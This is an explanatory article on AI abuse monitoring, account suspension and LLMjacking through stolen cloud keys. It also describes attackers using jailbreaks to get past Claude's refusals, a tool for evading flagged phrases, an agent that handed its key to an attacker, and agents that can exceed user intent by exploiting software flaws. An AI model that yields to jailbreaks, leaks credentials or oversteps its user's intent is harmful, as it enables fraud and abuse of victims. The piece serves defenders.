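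EFS lets customers keep the text in their own storage, encrypt it with their own keys, and have automated systems do all of the provider's review. Customers can adopt each of these options separately. Anthropic says the automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. It has not said how long the window is. Customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer, but Anthropic does not charge for EFS.

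When the system detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Pogorelec explains that a case contains no prompts or responses, so the team can pass it through its usual alert software without spreading confidential text. An analyst has to look up the conversations in the company's own logs to find out what happened. The system can also report an AI agent that goes beyond its user's intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

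The arrangement gives sensitive material to the people already cleared to read it, but it also leaves them to do the reviewing. As Help Net Security put it, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A large bank already has a team for this, but a smaller company might leave the alerts unread, and monitoring would then achieve very little.

EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). Two days later, Pogorelec listed it as available on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry still to come. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the host runs the detection system and the data never leaves the host's environment. At least for EFS customers on Google Cloud, neither Anthropic's nor Google's staff can read Claude traffic.

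Anthropic checks each organisation's eligibility for EFS, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling in the application form does not guarantee access. The June rule still applies to everyone without EFS, including non-enterprise subscribers, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported.

While EFS was in preparation, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention. It extended this temporary offer to Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. The offer covers a customer's own internal business applications. That presumably includes use by the bank's programmers, but perhaps not a chatbot that serves the public.

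The temporary offer on Bedrock ends on 31 December 2026. AWS says it will then keep all of these customers' traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis, and that customer-owned storage and keys are planned as part of EFS. The beta already covers Bedrock, so a customer that sets up its own storage in time can keep the text there. Otherwise, it must let AWS hold the text or, presumably, give up the Fable models.

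The AWS page with this deadline names only Fable 5 and 5.1, so Fable 5.2 customers should ask AWS for their date. Foundry customers have even less information to plan with, because Anthropic says only that its temporary offer is available "for a limited time", and EFS was not yet available on Foundry in late November.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, two weeks before EFS, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, for customers of OpenAI's own API. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule, but EFS soon narrowed the difference.

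Private Safety Processing also looks for patterns across related requests. With zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls. In both versions, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI's staff cannot read the content, even after a flag, unless the customer shares it.

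OpenAI still keeps flagged images from all its zero-retention customers for a person to check, because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

By autumn, OpenAI's API documentation included both versions. Customers who want zero data retention with Private Safety Processing have to set up their own storage. OpenAI can also rule out zero data retention on a model for particular customers, after telling them in writing. Under this second version, called Private Retention, OpenAI keeps their text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and its staff may not read the logs unless the law requires it.

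| Arrangement, late 2026 | Who stores the text | Provider staff who may read it | Who receives the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, standard monitoring | Microsoft, if needed for human review | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring | Nobody | None | Microsoft |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | AWS, flagged traffic only | None mentioned | AWS |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable | AWS, all traffic | AWS's | AWS |
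| EFS with all three parts | Customer | None | Customer |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | None | Customer; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | None, unless the law requires it | Customer; OpenAI gets category and severity |

In both systems, the customer has to trust that the provider's software reports only what it should. Confidential computing, which OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, could make this easier to check. A processor runs the software in an area that the machine's operator cannot read, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify which software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. An update, for example, changes the program that the customer has verified.

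The provider also has to trust the customer, because a customer who owns the storage might delete a conversation early or withdraw the key. Anthropic's announcement of EFS doesn't cover what would happen then. The provider could probably detect missing records if it kept a count or a digital fingerprint of each exchange, but it couldn't recover the text.

### When the customer is the abuser

EFS works well for customers who want to stop the misuse. A bank would want to know if a thief was using its key, or if an employee was using Claude to attack another company. But a security consultancy with access to EFS could itself use Claude to break into companies that never hired it. If the system detected the pattern, it would deliver a Safety Case to the consultancy, and the attackers could ignore it or use it to work out which behaviour to avoid.

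Anthropic's first protection is the eligibility check. It probably works well for large regulated companies, which have auditors and a reputation to lose and are unlikely to be fronts for criminal groups. The check is weaker when another business stands between Anthropic and the customer. Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to offer zero data retention to their own business customers, on terms it negotiates with the seller. If EFS later works the same way, alerts about an abuser could go to a software company that earns money from the abuser's account.

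Anthropic also says that its Usage Policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers on the temporary zero-retention offer, and that it may withdraw the offer because of misuse. To do so, it would have to learn of the misuse, but under EFS the flags go "directly to the customer", and neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's account of the beta mentions a copy for Anthropic or the host. The ban on access by their staff covers the content of conversations, so both companies could receive flags that left out that content. If they receive no flags, they will have to rely on victims' complaints and on classifiers that judge one request at a time. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage because such classifiers were not enough.

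OpenAI has a clearer answer because it receives a signal about every case, which it can use to decide on enforcement. If the consultancy used OpenAI's models, OpenAI would learn of a severe cyber alert, for example, and could act without the consultancy's cooperation.

It is hard to act fairly on so little information. In the earlier example with two classifiers in a row, about half of the remaining flags were wrong, and OpenAI could not tell from a category and a severity level whether a particular customer's flag was one of them. A customer can appeal by sharing the conversations, but a law firm may not be free to do so, and a dishonest customer could share an edited version, which OpenAI could not detect without an independent record.

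Under an option called Safety Retention, OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep the text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. This gives OpenAI evidence that a classifier's signal alone doesn't provide, but only from that point on. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a customer misusing the models has time to stop or switch providers before anyone can read the flagged text.

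## Warning, suspending and terminating accounts

A host that suspects misuse can respond, from mildest to harshest, by refusing a request, emailing the customer, slowing the customer's traffic, cutting off one model, suspending the whole AI service or closing the cloud account. All three hosts reserve the right to skip some of these steps.

### Notice and deadlines

AWS may suspend Bedrock customers who don't answer the questions it emails them, but it gives no deadline for replying. It has a more detailed procedure for complaints from outsiders, such as reports of phishing or attempted break-ins. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, AWS sends the customer the complaint, sometimes with a deadline, which it may extend in exceptional cases. It also alerts the account team of any customer on its Enterprise or Unified Operations support plan, so a large bank is less likely to miss the email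 than a small firm.

The AWS Customer Agreement lets AWS suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" for a security risk, possible liability, suspected fraud or a material breach. AWS may terminate the agreement if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days, or at once if the problem can't be fixed. The suspension clause was still in the version dated 14 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas. AWS can also end its agreement with any customer for any reason on 30 days' notice, so it doesn't have to prove misuse to drop a customer it distrusts.

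Microsoft publishes no deadline for answering its abuse emails, and it may withhold the usual chance to explain or fix the problem if the abuse is severe or recurring. It can also limit how many requests a customer sends (throttling). *Azure OpenAI Exploitation & Security Failure*, a customer's complaint site, reproduces a mid-2025 warning in which Microsoft appears to threaten throttling. For its direct Gemini API, Google lists temporary usage limits as a step between an email and a temporary suspension.

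Google's cloud terms are the most specific about time. In the October 2025 version, Google agrees to notify customers who violate its Acceptable Use Policy and give them 24 hours to correct the violation before it suspends anything (Google Cloud, 2025). If the notice reached the bank on a Friday evening, Google could suspend the chatbot before the staff came back on Monday.

Google may also skip those 24 hours and suspend a customer immediately for breaching its restrictions on use. Because one of those restrictions forbids violating the Acceptable Use Policy, Google can choose whether to allow the 24 hours or suspend immediately for the same violation. It may also suspend immediately to protect its services or other customers, to comply with the law, or because it suspects an intruder. A customer who asks will normally get the reason, but only after the suspension. ConductAtlas (2026) compared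 Google's September 2026 terms with the previous version and found that the suspension clause had not changed, but that Google had given itself the right to terminate immediately if it decides that a customer's material breach cannot be cured.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Sometimes set in the notice | Not published | 24 hours to correct a violation, with wide exceptions |
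| Grounds for acting at once | Security risk, liability, suspected fraud, material breach | Severe or recurring abuse | Danger to the service or other customers, suspected intrusion, legal duty, breach of use restrictions |
| What the customer can lose | One model, Bedrock or all of AWS | Access to the AI models | The AI platform or all of Google Cloud |
| How to contest it | Reply to the notice | Request a review | Appeals page |

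### What a suspension takes away

A suspension may also stop services that were not involved in the misuse. Google Cloud can suspend a project (a group of resources that a customer manages together), a user's access to Google Cloud, a billing account or a person's entire Google account. When it suspends a project, everything running there stops, including software that has nothing to do with AI. When it suspends a billing account, every project that the account pays for stops. Someone who loses a Google account also loses products such as Drive and Photos, and if that person was a project's only owner, the project stops too. Google advises customers to give each project several owners.

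In *Urgent*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, a customer complained that an automated flag on one AI project in March 2026 had locked them out of their whole Google Cloud account. The customer believed the flag was a false alarm or the result of a leaked key.

Customers can also lose their data. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and deletes it about 30 days later. AWS normally leaves a departing customer's data in place for 30 days, but it doesn't promise this to customers it terminates for cause. During a suspension, AWS may keep charging fees, and it gives none of its usual credits for downtime.

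### Appeals

AWS customers contest a notice by replying to it. If AWS has switched off a customer's server, the customer can't remove a phishing page from it, so AWS tells customers in this position to explain that and promise to fix the problem as soon as they regain access.

Google has a formal appeals page, and Google Cloud asks customers what caused the problem, what they have done about it, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether someone had broken into the project. Google says on its support site that customers can expect an answer within two business days in most cases. But in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, Google community manager ErikaB (2026) acknowledged in May 2026 that customers sometimes waited up to three weeks, with severe outages in the meantime. Customers who submitted a second appeal could lose their place in the queue.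 ErikaB wrote that many of the suspensions involved suspected key misuse or hijacked accounts, so many of the waiting customers were probably victims themselves.

Microsoft's abuse detection can also block a customer's Azure OpenAI resource automatically. In *Azure AI Foundry*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Le (2026) reported being unable to deploy any model for days after sending a small batch of requests. A Microsoft moderator replied that the block was intentional, that frequent or repeated calls could trigger it, and that Le would have to appeal. In *Azure AI Foundry HTTP 403 "unusual behavior" block on Elevate-grant resource*, another customer, BharatDharmaAcademyLimited (2026), complained that it couldn't open a support ticket because its support plan was too basic. Both accounts come from frustrated customers, and neither thread shows whether the block was justified.

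In all of these procedures, the host reviews its own decision.

### How a developer can have a customer cut off

A developer that doesn't operate the service itself, such as Anthropic on Bedrock or Google Cloud, has to work through the host.

Usually, a model's developer only has to write the rules, and the cloud platform enforces them. Google uses its abuse monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms as well as its own, and Google Cloud's addendum for "Advanced AI" covers any use restrictions in the customer's other contract terms. Google can therefore suspend a customer for breaking Anthropic's rules without Anthropic learning who the customer was. The addendum also requires resellers to give Google enforceable rights over the customers they supply.

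A developer may instead learn of an abuser from its own API or from a victim. Suppose Anthropic catches a company running a phishing operation through Anthropic's API and suspects that the company also uses Bedrock. Anthropic can't search Bedrock's accounts, so it would have to give AWS the company's name, web domain or payment details and ask AWS to look for a match. AWS might not find the company if it signed up under another name. Cohere's terms expressly let Cohere require a host to suspend a customer.

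A developer can also withdraw a model from everybody, which requires no knowledge of individual customers. Anthropic did this after the export control order of June 2026. AWS's Customer Agreement lets AWS terminate immediately if its relationship with a technology partner ends or the partner requires changes to the service. AWS may also terminate to comply with a government request. Withdrawing a model is far too drastic a response to one abusive customer, but the possibility gives a developer some leverage over a host that won't enforce its terms.

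### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

The best-documented case of a host cutting off a powerful customer began with a newspaper investigation. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Azure to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Amnesty International described a system that collected, replayed and analysed millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

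Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August and said its standard terms prohibit this kind of use. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling for the review, with technical help from an independent consultancy. Employees were already pressing the company over its work for Israel, and The New Arab reported that a dozen had been fired or arrested after protests.

Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers examined the company's business records and did not open the unit's stored content. They therefore couldn't listen to recordings or check whose calls the files contained. But a cloud company knows how much storage a customer uses, where the storage is and which services the customer buys. Microsoft found evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and this evidence supported parts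 of the Guardian's account, according to WN Hub's *Microsoft has "ceased and disabled" certain services to Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025). Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), a Reuters report, called the evidence preliminary.

On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of services, including some cloud storage and AI services, to one unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other products, some of them for security and military purposes. TechYes reported that the protest group No Azure for Apartheid complained that most of the contract was intact.

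Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's report, and by then the unit had apparently moved the recordings. The Guardian's sources said the unit took the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to transfer it to AWS, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon didn't respond to the Guardian's request for comment. Microsoft had stopped its own services from supporting the surveillance, but the unit presumably still had the recordings.

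Microsoft learned of this use from journalists, not from a classifier. Prompt monitoring would have helped little, because the main allegation concerned stored files. The case shows that a host can enforce its terms without reading content if an outsider makes an accusation detailed enough to check against the host's records.

### Whether other clouds learn of a ban

Amazon could read about Microsoft's decision in the newspapers, but few suspensions make the news. The abuse procedures that AWS, Microsoft and Google publish for their AI services don't include telling rival clouds about a suspension, although the companies may share this information in other ways. AWS's reports of apparent child sexual abuse material could lead to criminal investigations, but other hosts can't use them to check whether a new customer has been banned elsewhere.

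A developer that sells through several clouds could sometimes recognise a customer that was removed from another service. If Anthropic removes a company from its own API and that company then signs up for Claude on Foundry, Anthropic may recognise the name because it runs both services. On Bedrock, recognising the company would depend on AWS.

A shared list would stop some abusers from moving to the next cloud. But a company that one host wrongly suspended could be shut out of all three while it waited for an appeal. Hosts would also have to tell their competitors about their customers, which many honest customers would dislike.

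### Railway's eight-hour outage

Railway is a hosting company that runs software for other businesses, partly on Google Cloud. It has more than three million users and around 10 million services, according to *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026). On 19 May 2026, Google suspended Railway's main account. Nobody has suggested that Railway was misusing an AI model, but the case shows the harm a mistaken suspension can do.

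Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) attributes the suspension to an automated action that wrongly affected Railway and extended to many other accounts. Google did not contact any of the affected customers beforehand. Railway's first alarm went off at 22:10 UTC, and its engineers found the cause nine minutes later. They filed an urgent request at 22:22, and Google restored access to the account at 22:29.

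The outage still lasted about eight hours. Google had stopped Railway's machines and cut off its disks and network, and each had to be recovered separately. The disks were ready by 23:54, but Railway couldn't serve traffic again until about 01:30. Restarting so much at once then generated so many requests to the code-hosting site GitHub that GitHub limited them, which blocked some logins and new software releases. Railway moved the incident to monitoring at 06:14 and declared it resolved at 07:58.

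Services that Railway ran on AWS and its own hardware also became unreachable, because the system that told its network where to send traffic was on Google Cloud. The network kept a temporary copy of this information. Once the copy expired, visitors got an error even though the services were still running. Railway accepted responsibility for this weakness in its design and began removing its dependence on a single cloud.

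Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) reported on it, so what triggered the automated action remained unknown. InfoQ quotes a Railway customer who made an emergency move to Azure after the outage. Railway was suspended despite being a large customer. Sharwood (2026), in *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*, reported Railway's complaint about getting such service after spending more than $10 million.

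Google had promised to be more careful after an earlier mistaken suspension, in which a customer had three business days to fix the problem or lose an entire project. 9to5Google reported that Google would stop automatic fraud suspensions for established customers who paid offline, delay them for established online customers, and have a second person review the rest. These promises concerned suspected fraud, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke them without knowing why its system suspended Railway.

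### Suspending at once or giving notice

The case for immediate suspension is that a program can send thousands of requests in an hour, so a criminal with 24 hours' notice could finish the job and save the results. Notice also gives the criminal a chance to delete evidence or prepare another account. If a thief is using the account, immediate suspension may save its owner a large bill.

One argument for giving customers notice before suspending them is that the host often doesn't know enough to judge. When misuse is rare, most flags can be wrong, and the customer may be the only one who can explain that an apparent attack was an authorised test. Another argument is that lifting a suspension doesn't immediately undo its effects. Google reversed its suspension of Railway within minutes, but the outage affected Railway's customers for most of a night.

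A simple calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Let p be the probability that the account is really abusive, H the harm that an abuser would do during the notice period, and C the cost of suspending an honest customer by mistake. Waiting costs pH on average, while suspending at once costs (1 − p)C. Immediate suspension does less harm on average if

p > C / (C + H).

Suppose an abuser would do $9,000 of damage in a day, and a mistaken suspension would cost a small customer $1,000. The cloud platform should then suspend the account immediately if it is more than 10% sure of abuse. If the customer is a hosting company that would lose $1 million, the platform should be more than 99% sure. In the earlier invented example with two classifiers, about half of the flags were right, which would justify suspending the small customer but not the hosting company.

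If the likely harm were $100 million, the host should suspend even the hosting company when the probability of misuse is about 1%. But the host could often take a milder step, such as cutting off only the AI model while the company's other services kept running. If that would cost the company $9,000 and the likely damage from misuse were also $9,000, the host could cut off the model at a 50% probability of misuse. A sensible host would therefore block the model or the suspicious key first and have a person call the customer before restricting anything else.

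A host bears little of the loss when it suspends a customer by mistake. AWS's Customer Agreement rules out claims for lost profits or the unavailability of its services, so the customer may recover very little. A host therefore has a financial reason to suspend small customers too readily, unless customers leave in protest.

### Why termination deters some customers more than others

An established company has a lot to lose if its cloud host terminates its account. It may keep its website, customer records and payroll with that host, and moving them could take months. It has also promised its own customers a working service. Even a modest risk of termination gives it a reason to supervise its employees and answer abuse notices promptly.

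The threat of losing an account deters some large customers less. Unit 8200 apparently moved an enormous archive within days, and Microsoft's decision left the ministry's other services running. For a customer with enough money and technical staff, losing one cloud provider can be just an inconvenience, especially if another will accept it.

Termination is least effective against someone who keeps nothing in the account. AWS requires only a valid email address and a valid form of payment to open one. A fraudster who loses an account after a week has already used the outputs and has no data or customers to lose. The penalty is the time and money it takes to get another email address and card, and a thief using someone else's account doesn't need either.

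## Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

A thief who uses the bank's key benefits from every check the bank passed when it signed up. Stricter checks on new customers don't help, because the customer is genuine. They may even make theft more attractive, since a well-vetted account can have higher limits and access to models that the thief couldn't get alone.

Sysdig, the security company that coined the word "LLMjacking" in 2024, defines it as unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through compromised credentials, APIs or exposed endpoints. The name comes from cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The first attackers used models that their victims had already enabled. CyberInsider reported that attackers later began enabling models themselves, and that Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on one day in July 2024.

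Enabling a model on Bedrock could require a use-case form. *When AI Gets Hijacked*, an account of 2024 break-ins by the security company Permiso, describes attackers who completed the form themselves or resubmitted the one the victim had already filled in. In the second case, AWS received an accurate description of the victim's business, but from the attackers.

### How keys leak

Anyone who copies an API key can use it. Programmers often paste a key into their code while testing and later publish the code on GitHub. Thieves also steal passwords, take over logged-in sessions and exploit flaws in the software that companies use to route requests between models.

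*Keys on Doormats* (2026) traced leaked, working credentials through old copies of websites and found that they stayed public for 12 months on average. About 10% disappeared in the first month. AWS and Azure credentials disappeared sooner than most, possibly because their owners had replaced them.

Some Google API keys became dangerous without anyone leaking them. Developers had long put these keys in public web pages to identify the site to services such as Maps, and some of the keys later gained access to Gemini. Willison (2026) reports that Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys, including several of Google's own, in a public archive of web pages from November 2025.

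METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lost a key in March 2026 (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, using an app with a login page. The app, which AI had largely written, had a flaw that silently disabled the login. METR suspects that the attacker found the site by searching lists of newly registered websites for words connected with AI. The attacker then asked an agent for its key, and the agent supplied it.

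### A subscription to other people's accounts

Most thieves have little use for a million model replies themselves, so they sell access. *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026 by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Google's security business Mandiant, describes this trade. It draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Because these companies had called in investigators, the study can't show how common such thefts are.

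*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google saw some criminals specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access. The sellers run gateways that Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool many stolen keys. A subscriber sends a prompt to the gateway, which forwards it with one of the keys and returns the answer. If a key stops working, the gateway can switch to another. The host sees only requests from its own customers' accounts, and the subscriber may not know whose account is being charged. Some sellers also add accounts they opened themselves to their gateways.

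One such service, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. *The LLMJacked cloud bill is affecting SA organisations* (Juma, 2026) reports that legitimate plans cost $100 to $250 and that Google believes Jet Night needs stolen keys to make a profit. Google linked the service to an attacker who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, equal to the revenue from about 16,700 monthly Jet Night subscriptions.

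The attacker made at least 1,040 calls a minute over the eight hours. If the whole bill came from those hours, it grew by about $2,080 a minute, or about $2 a call. That is expensive for a short chat but plausible for an agent that sends long files with every request. The published accounts don't quite establish that all the charges fell within the eight hours. Google's summary of its cases includes charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access, so this bill may have built up over a longer period. At $100,000 a day, it would have grown by about $69 a minute.

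### When a limit or an alarm would have worked

The table shows when different controls would have taken effect at each rate. The limits are invented, apart from the $250 cap and ten-minute delay, which come from Google's direct Gemini API.

| Control | At $2,080 a minute | At $69 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| $250 cap, enforced at once | 7 seconds | Under 4 minutes |
| $250 cap, enforced 10 minutes late | 10 minutes; about $21,000 spent | 14 minutes; about $940 spent |
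| Alert at $10,000 | 5 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| $100,000 cap | 48 minutes | 24 hours |
| Someone checks the bill once a day | After the attack; nearly $1 million spent | Up to $100,000 spent |

An alert doesn't stop the charges by itself. If it arrived at night and the person on duty took an hour to cancel the key, the victim would lose another $125,000 at the faster rate. A cap is safer, but it also shuts down the customer's own service when business is unexpectedly good, so many companies prefer alerts.

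A limit on the number of requests would also have helped. At 100 requests a minute, the attacker could have made at most 48,000 in eight hours, costing about $96,000 at $2 each. But the limit has to cover the whole account. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted service accounts (identities for software) while watching the victim's charges on the billing page. A separate limit on each service account would have started again from zero whenever the attacker created a new one.

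In several of Google's cases, the victim had never used the cloud's AI models before the attacker turned them on. An alert set for that first activation would have gone off before the attacker ran up any charges. A company that doesn't use these models can block them across its cloud account.

Alarms are least useful to customers whose normal use is large and erratic. The thief who stole METR's key used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, and METR's staff mistook the activity for their own work. They were used to huge test runs and spurious error messages, and not all of them could see on their dashboard which requests had exceeded the rate limit. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to prompt questions, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR says it eventually recognised the theft itself and then told the developer.

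Hosts can also weaken their own limits. Herm-an (2026), a blogger relaying reporting by The Register, wrote that Google had begun raising some customers' spending caps automatically in April 2026. When use surged, the cap could rise from $250 to $100,000 for a customer who had been active for 30 days and spent more than $1,000 in total. This avoids interrupting a growing business, but a thief's traffic looks much like sudden growth. At the faster rate in the table, the higher cap would let a thief continue for 48 minutes instead of 7 seconds.

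### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Few hosts have taken LLMjackers to court. The best-known case is Microsoft's, against a group it calls Storm-2139, which collected Azure OpenAI keys that customers had exposed in public. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services* dates the alleged misuse to July and August 2024. The defendants allegedly also had software that helped them identify phrases Microsoft and OpenAI flagged, so they could avoid them.

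Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. Many were sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft did not name the celebrities and kept the images and prompts out of its court filings.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, under which Microsoft seized a website the group relied on. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group speculated in their chat channels about who the defendants were. Some posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members, and one message described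 a proxy service with more than 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft did not confirm.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft announced an amended complaint that named four people:

- Arian Yadegarnia, known as "Fiz", of Iran
- Alan Krysiak, known as "Drago", of the United Kingdom
- Ricky Yuen, known as "cg-dot", of Hong Kong
- Phát Phùng Tấn, known as "Asakuri", of Vietnam

In the complaint, Microsoft alleged that Yadegarnia controlled stolen Azure keys as well as a web page and code repository for a tool called de3u. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing referrals to police in the United States and abroad.

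No conviction or final judgment appears to have followed. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists past cases up to June 2026, says this case led to the seizure of the group's domains and cut off its income, but mentions no arrest or damages. It does report such results for some other cases, including prison sentences in Egypt for sellers of phishing kits. There may be criminal cases that are not yet public. Three of the four named defendants live outside the United States and Europe, and damages awarded by a US court would be hard to collect from someone in Iran.

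The lawsuit helped Microsoft find the people behind the misuse. Monitoring could not have done this, because Microsoft's records would have pointed to the customers whose keys the group had stolen.

### What happened when researchers leaked keys

Researchers can measure how fast thieves and hosts react by leaking a key on purpose. Permiso did this with Bedrock in 2024, after several clients had suffered LLMjacking. The clients had kept AWS's default logging, which leaves out prompts and outputs, so they couldn't tell what the thieves had been doing. Permiso set up an account with full logging and put the account's key in a file on GitHub.

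| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Attackers try the key within minutes; AWS finds it and emails Permiso |
| 1 August | AWS finds the key again and restricts it, but the restriction doesn't cover Bedrock |
| 5 August | One attacker's use rises into the thousands of requests |
| 6 August | AWS blocks the account from further use of Bedrock |

Over two days, the thieves made more than 75,000 successful requests, nearly all for sexual role-play. Someone was apparently running a chat service for paying users and had used common jailbreaks to get past Claude's refusals. A small share of the conversations involved the sexual abuse of children. Krebs on Security (2024) put Permiso's bill at $3,500, or less than 5 cents a request.

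AWS blocked the account 42 days after the first misuse, but only about 35 hours after heavy use began. AWS objected that the researchers had ignored basic security practice and its warnings. That is fair, since an ordinary customer who read the first email could have replaced the key that day. But AWS already knew on 1 August that the key was public, and its restriction did not cover Bedrock, the service thieves wanted most. AWS added Bedrock to the restriction shortly before Permiso published its findings in October, so it would probably do better in the same test today.

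The test reveals little about whether AWS could detect the content, because AWS's automated systems acted just after requests jumped, and neither company has said whether the prompts played any part. Some thieves avoid accounts that record prompts. A popular program for sharing stolen keys checks for this logging and, by default, won't use a key if it is on. Customers can therefore deter some thieves by turning on logging.

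The security company Entro ran a similar test, which GBHackers (2025) reported that April. According to Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Entro posted working AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and Pastebin, a site for sharing text. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes at the fastest. Thieves checked the account's spending and listed its models, then tried hundreds of times to use them. Because Entro had limited the keys' permissions so that no model would answer, the test could not measure how quickly AWS would stop real misuse. Entro sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them look fast, but Permiso's key also attracted thieves within minutes.

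Researchers who set traps in 2026 mostly imitated AI servers that companies run themselves. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days ending in January 2026 and traced some of them to a marketplace that resold access. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) recorded 290,887 interactions over 84 days, most of them automated searches for servers and models. These traps confirm that criminals constantly scan for free AI, but they involved no cloud host, so the researchers could not measure how one responds.

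A 2026 test by the security company Aikido measured a host's systems, but only from the point where the customer has found the leak. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes how Aikido created Google keys, deleted them and kept sending requests. Some of Google's servers rejected a deleted key within seconds, while others accepted it for up to 23 minutes. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* gives a median of about 16 minutes across ten trials. Herm-an gives a delay of four seconds for a similar problem at AWS.

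At the faster rate in the Jet Night example, 23 minutes could cost up to $48,000, although the thief's requests would fail when they reached the quicker servers. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a highest-priority bug.

### Dividing the defence

Both the host and the customer have to act for most defences to work.

| Defence | Host | Customer |
|---|---|---|
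| Short-lived credentials | Issues them and makes them easy to use | Replaces permanent keys with them |
| Scanning for leaked keys | Searches public sites and restricts what it finds | Searches its own code and replaces leaked keys |
| Quotas and spending caps | Sets safe defaults and enforces limits quickly | Sets limits close to its real needs |
| Billing alarms | Reports spending promptly | Turns them on and has someone read them |
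| Cancelling a key | Makes the cancellation take effect at once | Notices the theft and cancels the key |

A program can prove its identity to the cloud and receive a short-lived credential, which might expire after an hour, instead of storing a permanent key. A thief who found such a credential in a year-old web page couldn't use it. But an hour would be long enough to spend $125,000 at the faster rate, so the customer still needs a spending cap. An intruder who controls the machine can also keep requesting new credentials. METR's attacker had arranged lasting access to the researcher's machine, so short-lived credentials might not have kept them out.

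Hosts are better placed than customers to search for leaked keys, because they can recognise the keys they issue and restrict them without waiting for the owner. Outsiders also help find leaks. According to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*, Microsoft accepts reports of exposed credentials through its security portal, while AWS directs customers who suspect a leak to its instructions and support staff. Thieves can try a key within minutes, so daily scans are too slow. A program that checks code before a programmer publishes it would be more useful.

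Customers can limit the damage from a theft by giving each key access to only the models and services it needs, and by using separate keys for testing and live products. If the bank's chatbot key worked only with one cheap model, a reseller would get little from it. Google also recommends multi-factor login that resists phishing. Juma suggests sending billing alerts to the security team as well as finance, since security staff are more likely to suspect a theft.

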